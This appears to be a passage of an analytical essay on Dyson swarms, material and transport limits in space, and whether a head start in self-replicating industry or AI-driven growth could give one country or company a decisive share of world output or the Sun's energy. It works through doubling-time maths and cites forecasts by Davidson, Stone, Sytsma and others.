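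Asteroids can shed heat more easily than a single planet because they are spread out, but the whole asteroid belt has a mass of only about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, less than 1% of Mercury's. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) repeats the Mercury loop and its conclusion that a swarm could take a matter of decades. It estimates that collecting 1% of the Sun's output with half-millimetre foil would take 0.7% of Mercury's mass, almost as much as the entire belt contains. Spread over the full sphere at Mercury's distance, the belt would provide at most 57 grams per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron seven thousandths of a millimetre thick. Stone's asteroid plan can therefore produce a full swarm only if the collectors are much thinner than the millimetre or so he describes, or much closer to the Sun, where less area is needed but the heat is greater. The belt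 has more than enough material for a thousandth of a swarm.

### Scarce elements

Even small amounts of a rare element add up over such an area. A full swarm at Mercury's distance with one milligram of copper per square metre would need 42 trillion tonnes of it, about 28,000 times the copper resources Binder lists for Earth. His panel design would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, about five times current human energy use. He thinks other designs could avoid caesium and that seawater could supply more iodine. But a swarm would need substitutions like those NASA's team made for its lunar factory.

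Mercury's iron is also hard to reach. The planet is about 70% metal, but Smith (2021) notes in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* that most of the iron is in the core and that the crust is only about 1% iron. The crust has more aluminium (7%), magnesium (10%) and silicon (29%), so the first collectors would probably use those, as Armstrong and Sandberg recognised. Stone suspects that the limiting material will be something rarer, such as one needed for onboard computers or the argon that some spacecraft engines use as propellant.

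### Transport between orbits

Mercury is one of the hardest planets to reach. Smith gives 12.58 kilometres per second as the change in speed a spacecraft needs to enter orbit there, compared with 2.83 for Mars. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese probe, left in 2018 on a planned seven-year route past three planets. If a shipment took that long, an industry that doubled every eight months would double more than ten times before it arrived, so the sender would have to order parts for a colony a thousand times larger than the one that existed at launch.

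Smith, then an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, preferred Mars for this reason. His swarm would have 5.5 billion mirror satellites of about 290 kilograms each, which a mass driver would launch into orbit around the planet. He estimated that within 50 years of starting, it could match the world's 2019 energy use, which is about one twenty-trillionth of the Sun's output. This would require an average of three and a half launches a second. By his figures, the satellites would intercept less than two parts in a trillion of the Sun's output. His abstract gives the swarm's efficiency as 0.74–2.77% of that output, but the percentage fits the share of the intercepted sunlight that would reach users.

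Travel time also limits an asteroid-based industry. Moving metal from the middle of the belt to Mercury's distance takes nearly a year on the lowest-energy path. An industry that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold during the trip, so each square kilometre of collector would have to produce about 34,000 more square kilometres a year, instead of the 134 in the Mercury model. Building and using the collectors in the belt would avoid the trip, but sunlight there is about 50 times weaker. At the Mercury model's weight per square metre, a collector would need about 130 days to collect as much energy as it took to make, and the industry couldn't double faster than about every three months. Thinner collectors would allow faster doubling here too.

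### Radiation, collisions and wear

Collectors also wear out. Temperatures on Mercury's surface swing between 449 °C and −170 °C, and radiation from the Sun damages electronics. Wear matters most to a slow-growing industry. If collectors last seven years on average, an industry that would otherwise double every five years barely grows, because nearly everything it makes replaces something that has failed. The same wear cuts the growth rate by about a fifth for an industry that doubles every year, and by less than 2% for one that doubles every month.

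If collectors last seven years, a completed swarm would have to replace a seventh of them every year. Each collector would also need steering, since one collision could scatter debris that causes others. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* warns that this danger, together with asteroid impacts, may make large swarms impossible to maintain for long periods. Armstrong and Sandberg were less worried, because there are already designs for orbits that keep the collectors apart, and each collector would have plenty of power for small corrections.

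## Does a head start turn into a dominant share?

The time an industry takes to double also determines how much an early start is worth. Suppose two actors build identical industries that double in a time D, and one starts a time T before the other. If each begins with the same amount of plant, S, then at time t the leader has S × 2^(t/D) and the follower has S × 2^((t − T)/D). Dividing the leader's total by the follower's cancels S and t and leaves

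R = 2^(T/D)

R is the leader's size relative to the follower's, and it stays the same for as long as both keep doubling at the same rate. If they continue until they have used up a fixed pool, such as the Sun's light, and neither takes anything from the other, the leader ends up with R/(1 + R) of the pool. The table shows what a one-year head start would give the leader.

| Doubling time | Doublings in one year | Leader's size relative to rival's | Leader's final share | Head start needed for a 90% share |
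|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 0.2 | 1.15 | 53% | 16 years |
| One year | 1 | 2 | 67% | 3.2 years |
| Six months | 2 | 4 | 80% | 19 months |
| One month | 12 | 4,096 | 99.98% | 14 weeks |

A lead of 3.2 doublings always gives a 90% share, and a lead of 6.6 doublings gives 99%. The best-supported estimate of the doubling time for robot factories is one year, so a one-year lead would leave a rival half the leader's size. A rival that large could still build many weapons, so a one-year lead falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

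A late starter can also catch up by starting with more plant. If it begins with m times as much plant as the leader did, R falls to 2^(T/D)/m. A competitor that starts a year late therefore needs twice the leader's starting plant to draw level if industry doubles every year, and 4,096 times as much if industry doubles every month.

### When bigger economies grow faster

In the simple case the ratio stays constant because both industries grow at the same rate. In his Forethought essay, Davidson considers what would happen if the larger economy also grew faster. At present a country can use its output to build more machines, but it can't use it to produce more workers at will. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work people can do, would change this if robots could do the physical work too. A country could then turn output into labour, and the labour into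 more output. Davidson expects growth to become superexponential, with a growth rate that itself rises, and illustrates it with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the output a country starts with and k is a constant. The equation follows from assuming that the growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY₀), which is impossible in a real economy, so the equation can describe growth only until physical limits slow it.

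Taking the reciprocal of both sides gives 1/Y = 1/Y₀ − kt. Each year, 1/Y falls by the same amount in economies of every size, so the difference in 1/Y between any two economies stays constant. We can use this to work out what happens to two blocs that start with 60 and 40 units of output and neither trade with nor learn from each other.

| Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
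|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 6,000 | 118 | 98% |
| 60,000 | 120 | 99.8% |

If the larger bloc starts with 60% of output, it reaches a 90% share after growing 16-fold, and the smaller bloc has only tripled its output by the time the larger one's becomes infinite. If the larger bloc starts with 51%, it has to grow nearly 200-fold to reach a 90% share.

The two economies can also be thought of as following the same path, with one a fixed number of years ahead. Forethought describes a country whose output is 50% larger than its rival's. At today's growth rate of about 3% a year, it is 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years, that lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large. This is the head-start formula with T fixed and D shrinking. The fast growth would have to last the full 14 years for the gap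 to become that wide.

The evidence that growth would behave like this is thin, and some of it comes from very long-run history. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* considers a more general equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B. Davidson's equation is the case where B is 1, but growth is superexponential for any B above zero. The commenter estimates B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. With that value, the bloc that starts with 60% would have to grow about 59-fold, rather than 16-fold, to reach a 90% share. The estimate also comes from a world in which ideas spread between countries, so it can't show that a single country would pull away from the others.

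Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published a review of two studies of "explosive growth", which both define as growth of 30% a year. The reviewer thinks the studies are useful as thought experiments but limited in their methods. Even at 30% a year, a one-year head start would make a country's economy only 1.3 times as large as an equal rival's, giving it 57% of their combined output.

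Growth rates also can't rise forever. Binder estimated that a solar economy on Earth could double about every two weeks at the fastest. Once both blocs reached whatever the limit is, they would grow at the same rate again and the ratio between them would stop changing.

### Trade and supply chains

The blocs in the table don't trade with each other. Countries that do trade grow more like a single economy, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. Davidson raises this as the first objection to his own argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded with each other but not with it, his equation implies that American output would rise by only half while theirs grew without limit.

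Davidson concludes that the argument holds only for a country or bloc that starts with more than half of world output. Such a bloc could pull ahead even without trade, so it could set the terms of whatever trade it allowed. A country with a quarter of world output wouldn't have that leverage, and he doubts that it could bargain its way up to half.

Forethought suggests that AI could lift one country past half of world output. By its account, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's, so an eightfold gain relative to the rest of the world would give the United States 72% of the total. The same gain would give China, which now produces about a fifth of world output, two-thirds. The comparison is loose because Britain started with a small share and never came close to producing half of the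 world's output. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced computer chips, for example, depend on specialised firms in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third. A country with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half, and it would regain its earlier output after 1.6 doublings. That takes 19 months if its economy doubles every year and seven weeks if it doubles every month. He thinks trade is more likely to end gradually than suddenly, and he isn't convinced by the objection.

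His answer relies on everyone losing the same proportion of their output. A country with 60% of world output keeps its majority only if its output shrinks by a factor less than 1.5 times everyone else's. If its output fell to a third while the others' fell to half, the two sides would be level. Which side loses more depends on who owns the hardest parts of the supply chain, and in chips no single country owns them all.

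### Copying the leader

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy what the leader had to invent. Countries such as Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting existing technologies. Davidson thinks the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. He also thinks the chart in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which showed how performance rose with computing time, made similar models much easier to build. Keeping physical products secret would be harder still, since anyone who obtains a robot can take it apart.

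Companies in the leading country would have good commercial reasons to help other countries expand their industry. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and AI is worth more when it has factories and workers to direct. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build advanced robots in existing German factories. Those robots, and the robots they go on to build, are then in Germany. If several AI companies compete for the business, the German firms might also keep most of the profit.

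A firm that sells a robot abroad is paid for the robot but not for what the buyer's country learns from it, so firms sell more than a government bent on dominance would want. The government could ban such sales, but the ban would make its own country poorer in the short run. Davidson can imagine a small group imposing a ban after seizing power in a coup, with obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their present export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is unsure whether copying would keep any country or bloc below 90% of world output.

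Some readers think he overrates copying. People leak secrets, spy and change jobs at a human pace, so if AI made a country's progress a hundred times faster, these channels would carry its ideas abroad no faster than before. But AI would help copiers too, since a system that can design a machine from scratch should be able to do so more easily with a sample to work from.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, works out when a lead in AI grows faster than rivals can erode it. He models a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them. One gap, x, is in the quality of their AI, and another, z, is in how widely they use it. When computing hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantages have worn off, the gaps change according to two equations:

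rate of change of x = λₓx + βz

rate of change of z = ρx + λ_z z

A negative λ means that the follower is closing that gap by copying or catching up. β measures how much the leader's AI improves with wider use, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. If λₓ is large and positive, because AI is rapidly improving AI, the lead widens without any help from β and ρ. When both λs are negative, the lead still widens if

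βρ > λₓλ_z

Suppose each gap would halve every five years if left alone, so λₓ and λ_z are both about −0.14. Then the lead grows whenever β and ρ are both above 0.14. Sytsma calls a lead a "decisive economic advantage" if it widens by itself in this way until the follower can no longer restore the balance. A shortage of hardware doesn't necessarily prevent this, since the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. When hardware is plentiful, a slow investment response delays the widening but doesn't reverse it.

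Sytsma simulated AI leads of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months under a wide range of assumptions. In some runs the lead faded, and in others even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. A follower that responded while the gap was small did far better than one that waited. The model is about AI on Earth, but in a space industry too, the leader's advantage would compound while followers tried to copy it.

The frequency of each result is much less informative, because there is no data on β or ρ and Sytsma drew both at random between 0 and 1. If λₓ is −0.15 and λ_z is −0.225, values in the middle of the range he uses for shrinking gaps, about 85% of such draws satisfy the condition for a widening lead. The simulations therefore show that both outcomes are possible, but not which is likelier. The equations also assume that followers don't copy harder as they fall further behind. Sytsma notes that if they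 did, the gap could stop growing at some very large size.

### Would the winners turn on each other?

Davidson's last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. Imagine 100 people who each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them form a trading bloc, they can outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and 14 of the 26 could do it again. After seven rounds, the bloc would have only two members. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

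Davidson doesn't think this would stop a determined leader. Members of a bloc that shares an ideology such as democracy may trust each other not to break away later, and they might use AI to make binding promises. A single country has less to fear, because its government can prevent half of the economy from cutting off the other half. That is a strong argument for a country, but an alliance has no government above it. The alliance of democracies that Davidson considers most likely to outgrow its rivals would therefore have to rely on trust and promises, and its largest member might well produce more than half of the alliance's output.

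### Taking what nobody owns

A country could also increase its share by taking unowned resources. Forethought's examples are the high seas, patents and the Sun's energy, which is far larger than the other two. Davidson leaves open what it would take for a country with 60% of world output to end up with 90% of the solar system, but the head-start formula can show this.

Suppose the country faces a single bloc that produces the other 40%. If both spend the same fraction of their output on space, start on the same day and double at the same rate, the split stays at 60 to 40 until all the sunlight is in use. To end up with 90%, the country must have nine times as much industry as its rival rather than one and a half times as much, so it needs a sixfold advantage. It could spend six times as large a fraction of its output on space as its rival does. Or it could start 2.6 doublings earlier, which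 is about two and a half years if industry doubles every year and 11 weeks if it doubles every month.

The country could get well over 60% without using force if the others didn't take space seriously or couldn't yet build the machines. A proportional split therefore depends on rivals who understand the stakes and have the technology to respond. Blocking rivals would make the split more lopsided, but it raises separate questions about what is physically possible in space.

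Superexponential growth would have the same effect without any head start, since the larger side would reach 90% after growing 16-fold. But superexponential growth seems less likely for a swarm than for a whole economy. In Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury model, the doubling time depends on how efficient the collectors are and how long they take to build, so a bigger swarm doesn't double any faster. A larger economy might improve the design faster because it can do more research. Once the design was settled, though, the simple formula would probably be more accurate.

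### One company against the world

Davidson also asks whether a company could outgrow everyone else. It would need a monopoly on the most capable AI, which it might gain by automating its research before its competitors did. It might keep the monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all the world's mental work, but it would still need machines and factories to make physical goods.

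Forethought puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four times a year's output, which is far more than any company could buy. In Davidson's example, the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left before someone matches its AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has.

The result depends almost entirely on the company's capital doubling every month. If it doubled once a year, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months, and the monopoly would have to last more than eight and a half years for the company to reach $400 trillion. The example also assumes that the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow in the meantime.

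Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI, so he would bet against the company at that point. He later added that the more relevant moment comes after AI has rapidly improved its own software, when faster doubling is more plausible. A company would find it easier than a country to avoid sales that help its rivals, but its government would have strong security reasons to step in as the company's industry grew large enough to supply an army. Overall, he considers the scenario plausible but unlikely.

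Stone describes a company that gets ahead without an AI monopoly. One or two firms come to dominate asteroid mining, and one of them starts using its mines to make solar panels, which power more mining. Its existing equipment and claims to asteroids give it a lead of about five years. If industry in space doubled every year, the company would be 32 times as large as an otherwise equal rival that started five years later, and would end up with 97% of the total.

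### Would anyone wait a year?

Stone has also estimated what it would cost a rival to catch up. In his model, the first mover's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years and about 150 times after five, so a rival starting then would have to invest 80 or 150 times as much to draw level. If the first mover spent $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would need $40 billion. Stone adds that building and launching that much hardware might take so long that the rival could never catch up.

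These figures imply that the collectors double about every eight months on average over the first four years, then slow to a doubling time of about 13 months in the fifth. The model is unpublished, so it is unclear why growth would slow. With a steady doubling time of one year, a rival starting four years late would need 16 times the outlay, or $8 billion. With a doubling time of one month, it would need about 280 trillion times the outlay, which nobody could pay.

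A large government could afford even the $40 billion, which is slightly less than McCalip's estimate for one large data centre in orbit. At $1,500 per kilogram, that sum would put at most about 27,000 tonnes into orbit, or some 270 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes, leaving nothing for the hardware. The rival would need more the longer it took to build and launch its hardware, because the first mover's collectors would still be multiplying.

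One reader objected that no such gap would open, because every faction with self-copying machines would start using them at once, on Earth or in space. The reader argued that nobody would allow a one-year gap because it would be decisive, and compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. That comparison is about right if industry doubles every three months, because an economy growing at 3% a year doubles about four times in a century. If industry doubled once a year, a government that waited a year would give up the equivalent of about 23 years of growth at today's rate, which it would still be very reluctant to do.

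Stone replied that the strongest powers might put all their resources into industry on Earth while a weaker one turned to space. He thinks this could work if the weaker power already had mines and factories in space, if its rivals were fighting for survival, or if it invested far more than anyone else thought sensible. In each case, the other powers could start expanding into space but choose not to.

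Stone and the reader agree that a long enough head start would be decisive, but they disagree about how long it would last. That depends on how long a rival needs to obtain the technology and how long it then takes to decide to use it. The reader's argument is about the decision, and it's a good one if governments understand what exponential growth does. Even then, they might be slow to decide. If industry doubled every month, a government that spent six months debating its budget would fall behind by a factor of 64.

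If only the leader has self-replicating machines for a year, its rivals lose that year however eager they are to expand. The most important assumption is therefore how many times the leader's industry can double before rivals obtain the technology. If an otherwise equal rival takes six months to copy it, the leader ends up with a 59% share when industry doubles every year and a 98% share when it doubles every month.

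Better AI would probably speed up both building and copying. If it made both ten times faster, T/D would stay the same, and so would the leader's share. The leader gains from better AI only if building speeds up more than copying does, or if its rivals' slowest step is one that AI can't speed up, such as getting a government to agree on a budget.

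## What advantages of moving first exist only in space?

Davidson objected to Stone that an economy can also benefit from a head start on Earth. He couldn't tell whether settling the solar system gives the first mover an extra advantage or whether Stone was describing superexponential growth in a new place. He guessed, though he said he might be wrong, that Earth has room for so much growth that one actor would gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone went to space. In that case, the contest for the Sun would add little.

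Stone agrees that the two threats are similar but thinks some advantages might exist only in space. An actor might shut everyone else out, or reach the best resources first and defend them. It might also start an industrial explosion in space early, which could help it in the long run because growth on Earth must eventually slow. Stone thinks about 70% of the long-term future will be decided on Earth, about 30% in the contest for the Sun, and almost none in the race for the galaxy. These are guesses, and he offers no model to support them.

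### How much room there is on Earth

Lifeboat Foundation's *Thermodynamic limits to economic growth on Earth* reports an estimate that, if output keeps requiring energy, the world economy could grow to at most 7,000 times its present size, or just under 13 doublings, before heat stopped it. Heat would cause problems before then. People now release about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, and a hundredfold rise to 4 watts would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels add less heat than reactors because most of the light they catch would have warmed the ground anyway.

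Davidson's objection still holds despite this limit if growth is superexponential. In his equation, a bloc that starts with 60% of world output reaches 90% when the world economy has grown about 11-fold. If energy use grew in step, the extra heat would have about a tenth of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. A bloc that starts with 51% would reach 90% only after about 110-fold growth, which is close to the point where heat becomes a serious problem. But if growth is only exponential, the blocs' shares never change, so extra room to grow doesn't help the leader. Both sides would reach Earth's limits with neither dominant, and space would still be open.

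Fast growth would also shorten the contest on Earth. Thirteen doublings take 13 years at one doubling a year. Forethought thinks physical labour could eventually double in days, and at one doubling every ten days, 13 would take about four months.

Space matters more to a leader with little land. A reader of Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world argued that even Israel could do so with a six-month lead in AI, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. If progress ran at 100 times its normal speed, six months would bring about 50 years of advances in military technology. The reader added that Israel would at some point have to conquer territory or expand into space, because otherwise the rest of the world would catch up. Covering all of Israel's roughly 22,000 square kilometres with solar panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would produce about 1.1 terawatts, about 5%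 of the energy people use today.

For a large country, space has to offer an advantage that a rival can't match by investing in proportion to its size. Forethought (2026) lists four possible ones in its summary of the podcast episode with Davidson and Avi Parrack, a physicist who worked on space expansion there: scarce orbital slots, more chances to iterate, space robotics, and mass that nobody has to launch from Earth. Stone's argument adds two more: holding the best sites and putting collectors closer to the Sun than a rival's.

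### Orbital slots

Orbits close to Earth are filling up. According to SCSP's *AI+ Space*, a US think tank analysis, the number of satellites rose from 1,500 in 2019 to over 13,000 in 2025, and forecasters expect 100,000 soon. Autonomy Global's *Space Is No Longer a Sanctuary* reports that about 10,000 belong to Starlink and that China has authorised more than 25,000 of its own. Each added satellite makes it harder for the next operator to launch without risking a collision. Some orbits are also better than others. A satellite that follows the line between day and night gets almost constant sunlight, which an orbital data centre needs.

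An early lead in orbit has lasted before. Phenomenal World (2026) traces the advantages of today's private operators to the Cold War, when the United States dominated satellite deployment and the rules for it. Governments controlled the international filings for orbits and radio frequencies and barred or tightly constrained competing systems.

But low orbit gives access to only a tiny part of the Sun's energy. If satellites filled every orbit up to 2,000 kilometres and blocked all the sunlight reaching that region, they would catch about 3 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is 15,000 times present human energy use but less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and it would leave Earth in the dark. There is far more room around the Sun, where a shortage of orbits wouldn't limit anyone until a swarm was well advanced. Orbital slots therefore help whoever builds the first industry near Earth, and could delay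 a rival at that stage. But an operator whose satellites last five years has to keep replacing them to keep its slots, and it has more satellites to lose than anyone else if a rival ignores its claim and a collision scatters debris.

### Practice

Frequent launches help a company find its mistakes sooner. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a paper from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that reusable rockets, learning by doing and making most parts in-house bring increasing returns, which concentrate the market in a few firms. SpaceX's Falcon 9 flies about 140 to 165 times a year and China's Long March 5 about 5 to 8 times, according to Fair Observer's *A Space Revolution Is Imminent*.

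The same comparison gives both rockets a price of about $3,250 per kilogram. That is a weak reason to doubt that experience alone pulls a leader far ahead, because the Chinese price is an estimate and SpaceX can charge much more than a flight costs it.

Experience would matter most if it made an industry grow faster for a long time. Suppose two industries start together with the same equipment, and one keeps a growth rate 10% higher than the other's. By the time the faster one has doubled 34 times, the slower one has doubled about 31 times and is less than an eighth of its size. To sustain its higher growth rate, the leader would have to keep its better designs secret throughout, which is hard with hardware that rivals can photograph, buy or capture.

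Some testing in space also takes a fixed amount of time. If a mining robot needs a year to reach an asteroid and show that it works, and engineers need five generations before it can copy itself, the work takes five years. A rival that starts a year late can fly many designs at once, but it can't use the results of one flight to design the next until they arrive. Better AI would help by predicting more of the results in advance. Without that, the rival stays a year behind however much it spends, so the value of the lead depends on how fast the industry doubles afterwards.

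Some of the advantage of moving first in robotics exists only in space, because only an actor with robots working in orbit or on the Moon collects data on how they cope there with vacuum, dust and weak gravity. But robots can learn most of what they need, such as how to grip a part or find a fault, in factories on Earth. A country with far more factory robots could therefore make up for having slightly less experience in space. No operator yet repairs data centres in orbit, so nobody has much of a lead.

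### Mass that is already there

On Earth, a late starter can catch up by converting factories it already owns. In space, it has to launch factories or build them there. The table shows what a rival would have to send to the Moon to match a leader that began with 100 tonnes, assuming that each kilogram landed requires launching four kilograms into low Earth orbit.

| Doublings the rival is behind | Plant it must land (tonnes) | Flights at 100 tonnes each |
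|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 32 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 128 |
| 10 | 102,000 | about 4,100 |
| 15 | 3.3 million | about 131,000 |

A rival with a large launch fleet could close a five-doubling lead within months, but a ten-doubling lead would be hard. Fair Observer's optimistic scenario for Starship has 300 to 1,000 or more flights a year from about 2030. Even at 1,000 flights a year, matching the leader's plant would take at least four years, and the leader would keep growing in the meantime. The rival could still grow its own industry from a small seed, but it would stay ten doublings behind. This is the clearest advantage that exists only in space, although it is the ordinary head start made harder to undo, so listing the two separately would be double-counting.

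Lunar industry would gain even more from a mass driver, which launches cargo without rockets. Using one megawatt, less than NASA's lunar factory would use, it could throw at most 11,000 tonnes a year clear of the Moon's gravity. Rockets would need 110 flights to put the same mass into low Earth orbit. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers* (2026) argues that China would gain a "decisive advantage" by building such a system first, because it would dominate mining and set the legal precedents. The council is a Washington think tank urging the United States to respond. The advantages it describes could last for decades, but that is well short of permanent world domination.

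The advantage of already having mass in space depends on whether space industry arrives before very capable AI. If AI comes first, say around 2030, nobody will have much on the Moon or the asteroids. If companies have been mining for 20 years when AI arrives, a small group might already own most of the equipment that the AI would use. One critic replied that early advantages would then become entrenched everywhere, including in armies, markets and governments on Earth, so space would deserve no special attention. But the table gives a reason to treat space differently, because a government on Earth can seize or rebuild a factory there much more easily than it can replace one on the Moon.

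### The best sites

Good sites on the Moon are scarce. The Sun shines for most of the year on a few ridges near the poles, and there is ice in dark craters nearby. Differences in sunlight between sites could matter a lot, since growth in Metzger and colleagues' lunar model depended heavily on the hours of sunlight. A rival left with a worse site could put up tall towers or bring batteries, but either would add mass.

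An actor can keep others away from a site without claiming to own it. Georgia Tech describes the worry that a country could restrict access to valuable sites on the pretext of protecting its scientific work. The Artemis Accords, a set of US-led principles for activity on the Moon, provide for "safety zones" around operations. Daily Journal's *Space Race 2.0* notes that some people see these zones as a practical way to coordinate, while others see them as a way to favour particular operators.

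No country is likely to have the Moon to itself for long. In a debate published by the Aerospace Corporation (2024), Namrata Goswami reports that senior Chinese officers describe the Moon as their country's focus for the next 20 years. In March 2026, NASA announced a $20 billion plan for a permanent outpost there, aiming to arrive before China, according to the Belfer Center's *New Space Race*.

Asteroids are harder to monopolise because there are so many of them. Ceres contains nearly two-fifths of the belt's mass, but a rival could build a thousandth of a swarm from what is left. Mercury would be a better target, since it has more than 100 times the mass of the whole belt in one place. But its surface covers 75 million square kilometres, and a first colony with a few square kilometres of panels couldn't stop a rival from landing on the far side without using weapons.

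### Shading a rival's collectors

Stone points out that an actor could place its collectors between the Sun and a rival's. The rival might then move closer still, and the race would continue until the collectors melted or became too expensive to cool. He thinks the actor with the best design might then win outright, making it less likely that several powers could share the Sun.

Shading a rival does little until the leader's swarm catches a large share of the Sun's output. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster, so their shadows sweep across the orbits outside them instead of staying on one rival. On average, a swarm that covers a thousandth of the sky around the Sun dims everything outside it by a thousandth. To halve a rival's sunlight, the leader would have to catch half of the Sun's output. The rival could also recover some of the blocked power, because the inner collectors eventually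 give off nearly all of it as heat, which engines farther out could use, though less efficiently than sunlight.

Moving closer has another effect, which helps latecomers. Collectors near the Sun need less area to catch the same light.

| Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Temperature of a black sheet facing the Sun | Area needed, relative to Mercury's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 K | 6.7 |
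| 0.39 (Mercury) | 530 K | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,050 K | 1/15 |
| 0.03 | 1,910 K | 1/166 |

A follower that built at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun would need a fifteenth of the collector area that a leader at Mercury's distance would need for the same power, a saving of almost four doublings. Aluminium melts at 933 K and iron at 1,811 K, so the follower would need better materials or mirrors that reflected most of the light. Its radiators would also offset some of the saving. But the leader could build there too, and its advantage would come from knowing how to build close to the Sun rather than from having started first. Being first would help only at the innermost distance where collectors can work, since nobody could build between that swarm and the Sun.

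### Ahead in space, behind on Earth

Parrack and Davidson also consider a case in which China's industry outgrows America's on Earth while the United States leads in space. They argue that SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. Everyone else would then make about ten flights for every 1,000 American ones, and a rival limited to ten flights a year would need almost 13 years to make up a deficit of five doublings.

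Stone thinks a power far behind on Earth could still win this way, because no economy on Earth could compete with a Dyson swarm. He would worry more about a rival on Earth with much better AI than about one with a larger economy.

An American lead in space would be vulnerable while the first seed grew. A 100-tonne seed that draws 1.7 megawatts uses about one twelve-millionth of the energy that people use today. It would have to double 23 or 24 times to match present energy use, and about 30 times to match an Earth economy that had meanwhile grown a hundredfold. Thirty doublings would take 30 years at one a year, or two and a half years at one a month. Throughout that time China would have the larger industry, and it could build rockets and send its own seeds. If seeds doubled once a year, China would need 128 flights to make up for starting five years late. The American lead would be safe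 only if China couldn't launch or didn't notice in time.

Launch technology is also further along than the industrial equipment it might carry. Starship reached orbit and released 26 satellites on 28 September 2026, but SpaceX has yet to show that it can refuel one ship from another and routinely recover and reuse both stages. A listener to an earlier Forethought podcast episode, *Will we put data centers in space?*, put the chance of either $100 per kilogram or daily Starship flights by 2032 at less than 5%. Nobody has built a self-replicating factory. If China has a comparable rocket by the time someone builds such a factory, the American lead in launch will have ended before it could become a lead in industry.

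The United States has a reason to use its lead in space launch as bargaining leverage while it lasts. Parrack and Davidson think first-mover advantages in space could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if no space race ever happens. China would have the most reason to make concessions if it expected Starship to stay unmatched until self-replicating machines were ready.

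## Could control of the Sun's output be turned into power over Earth?

An actor that won control of the Sun's output would own collectors tens of millions of kilometres away, while the governments on Earth would still have their land, factories and armies. According to *How to make the future better*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a billionfold gain in energy could let one country or company outgrow and dominate others without military action. Outgrowing them would follow directly from having that much more energy, but dominating them would not. To do that, the owner could sell energy or computing that Earth couldn't do without, make so many goods and machines that Earth's own industry no longer mattered, or use force.

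### Selling energy

Collectors in orbit could send power anywhere on Earth around the clock, which SCSP mentions as a way to meet AI's energy demands. Selling this power would give the owner leverage over Earth only if customers had no other good source and Earth could absorb a large amount of it.

Waste heat limits how much energy Earth can absorb. Importing 100 times present energy use, about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, would add roughly 4 watts per square metre of heating, about the same as doubling carbon dioxide. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the heating from the extra greenhouse gases now in the air at 2.7 watts per square metre.

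They estimate the warming by finding the temperature at which the planet would radiate away both the sunlight it absorbs and the added heat:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/(S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the average surface temperature, 288 kelvin, and Q is the added heat per square metre. S is the strength of sunlight at Earth, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction of that sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3. The table applies this formula to imported power. Its last column compares each amount with the output of a swarm that catches a thousandth of the Sun's light.

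| Imported power (watts) | Multiple of present use | Added heat (W/m²) | Warming | Share of the swarm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 °C | 1 part in 1.9 billion |
| 2 × 10¹⁵ | 100 | 3.9 | 1.2 °C | 1 part in 190 million |
| 1 × 10¹⁶ | 500 | 20 | 6 °C | 1 part in 38 million |
| 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1,100 | 41 | 12 °C | 1 part in 18 million |
| 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4,400 | 173 | 42 °C | 1 part in 4.3 million |

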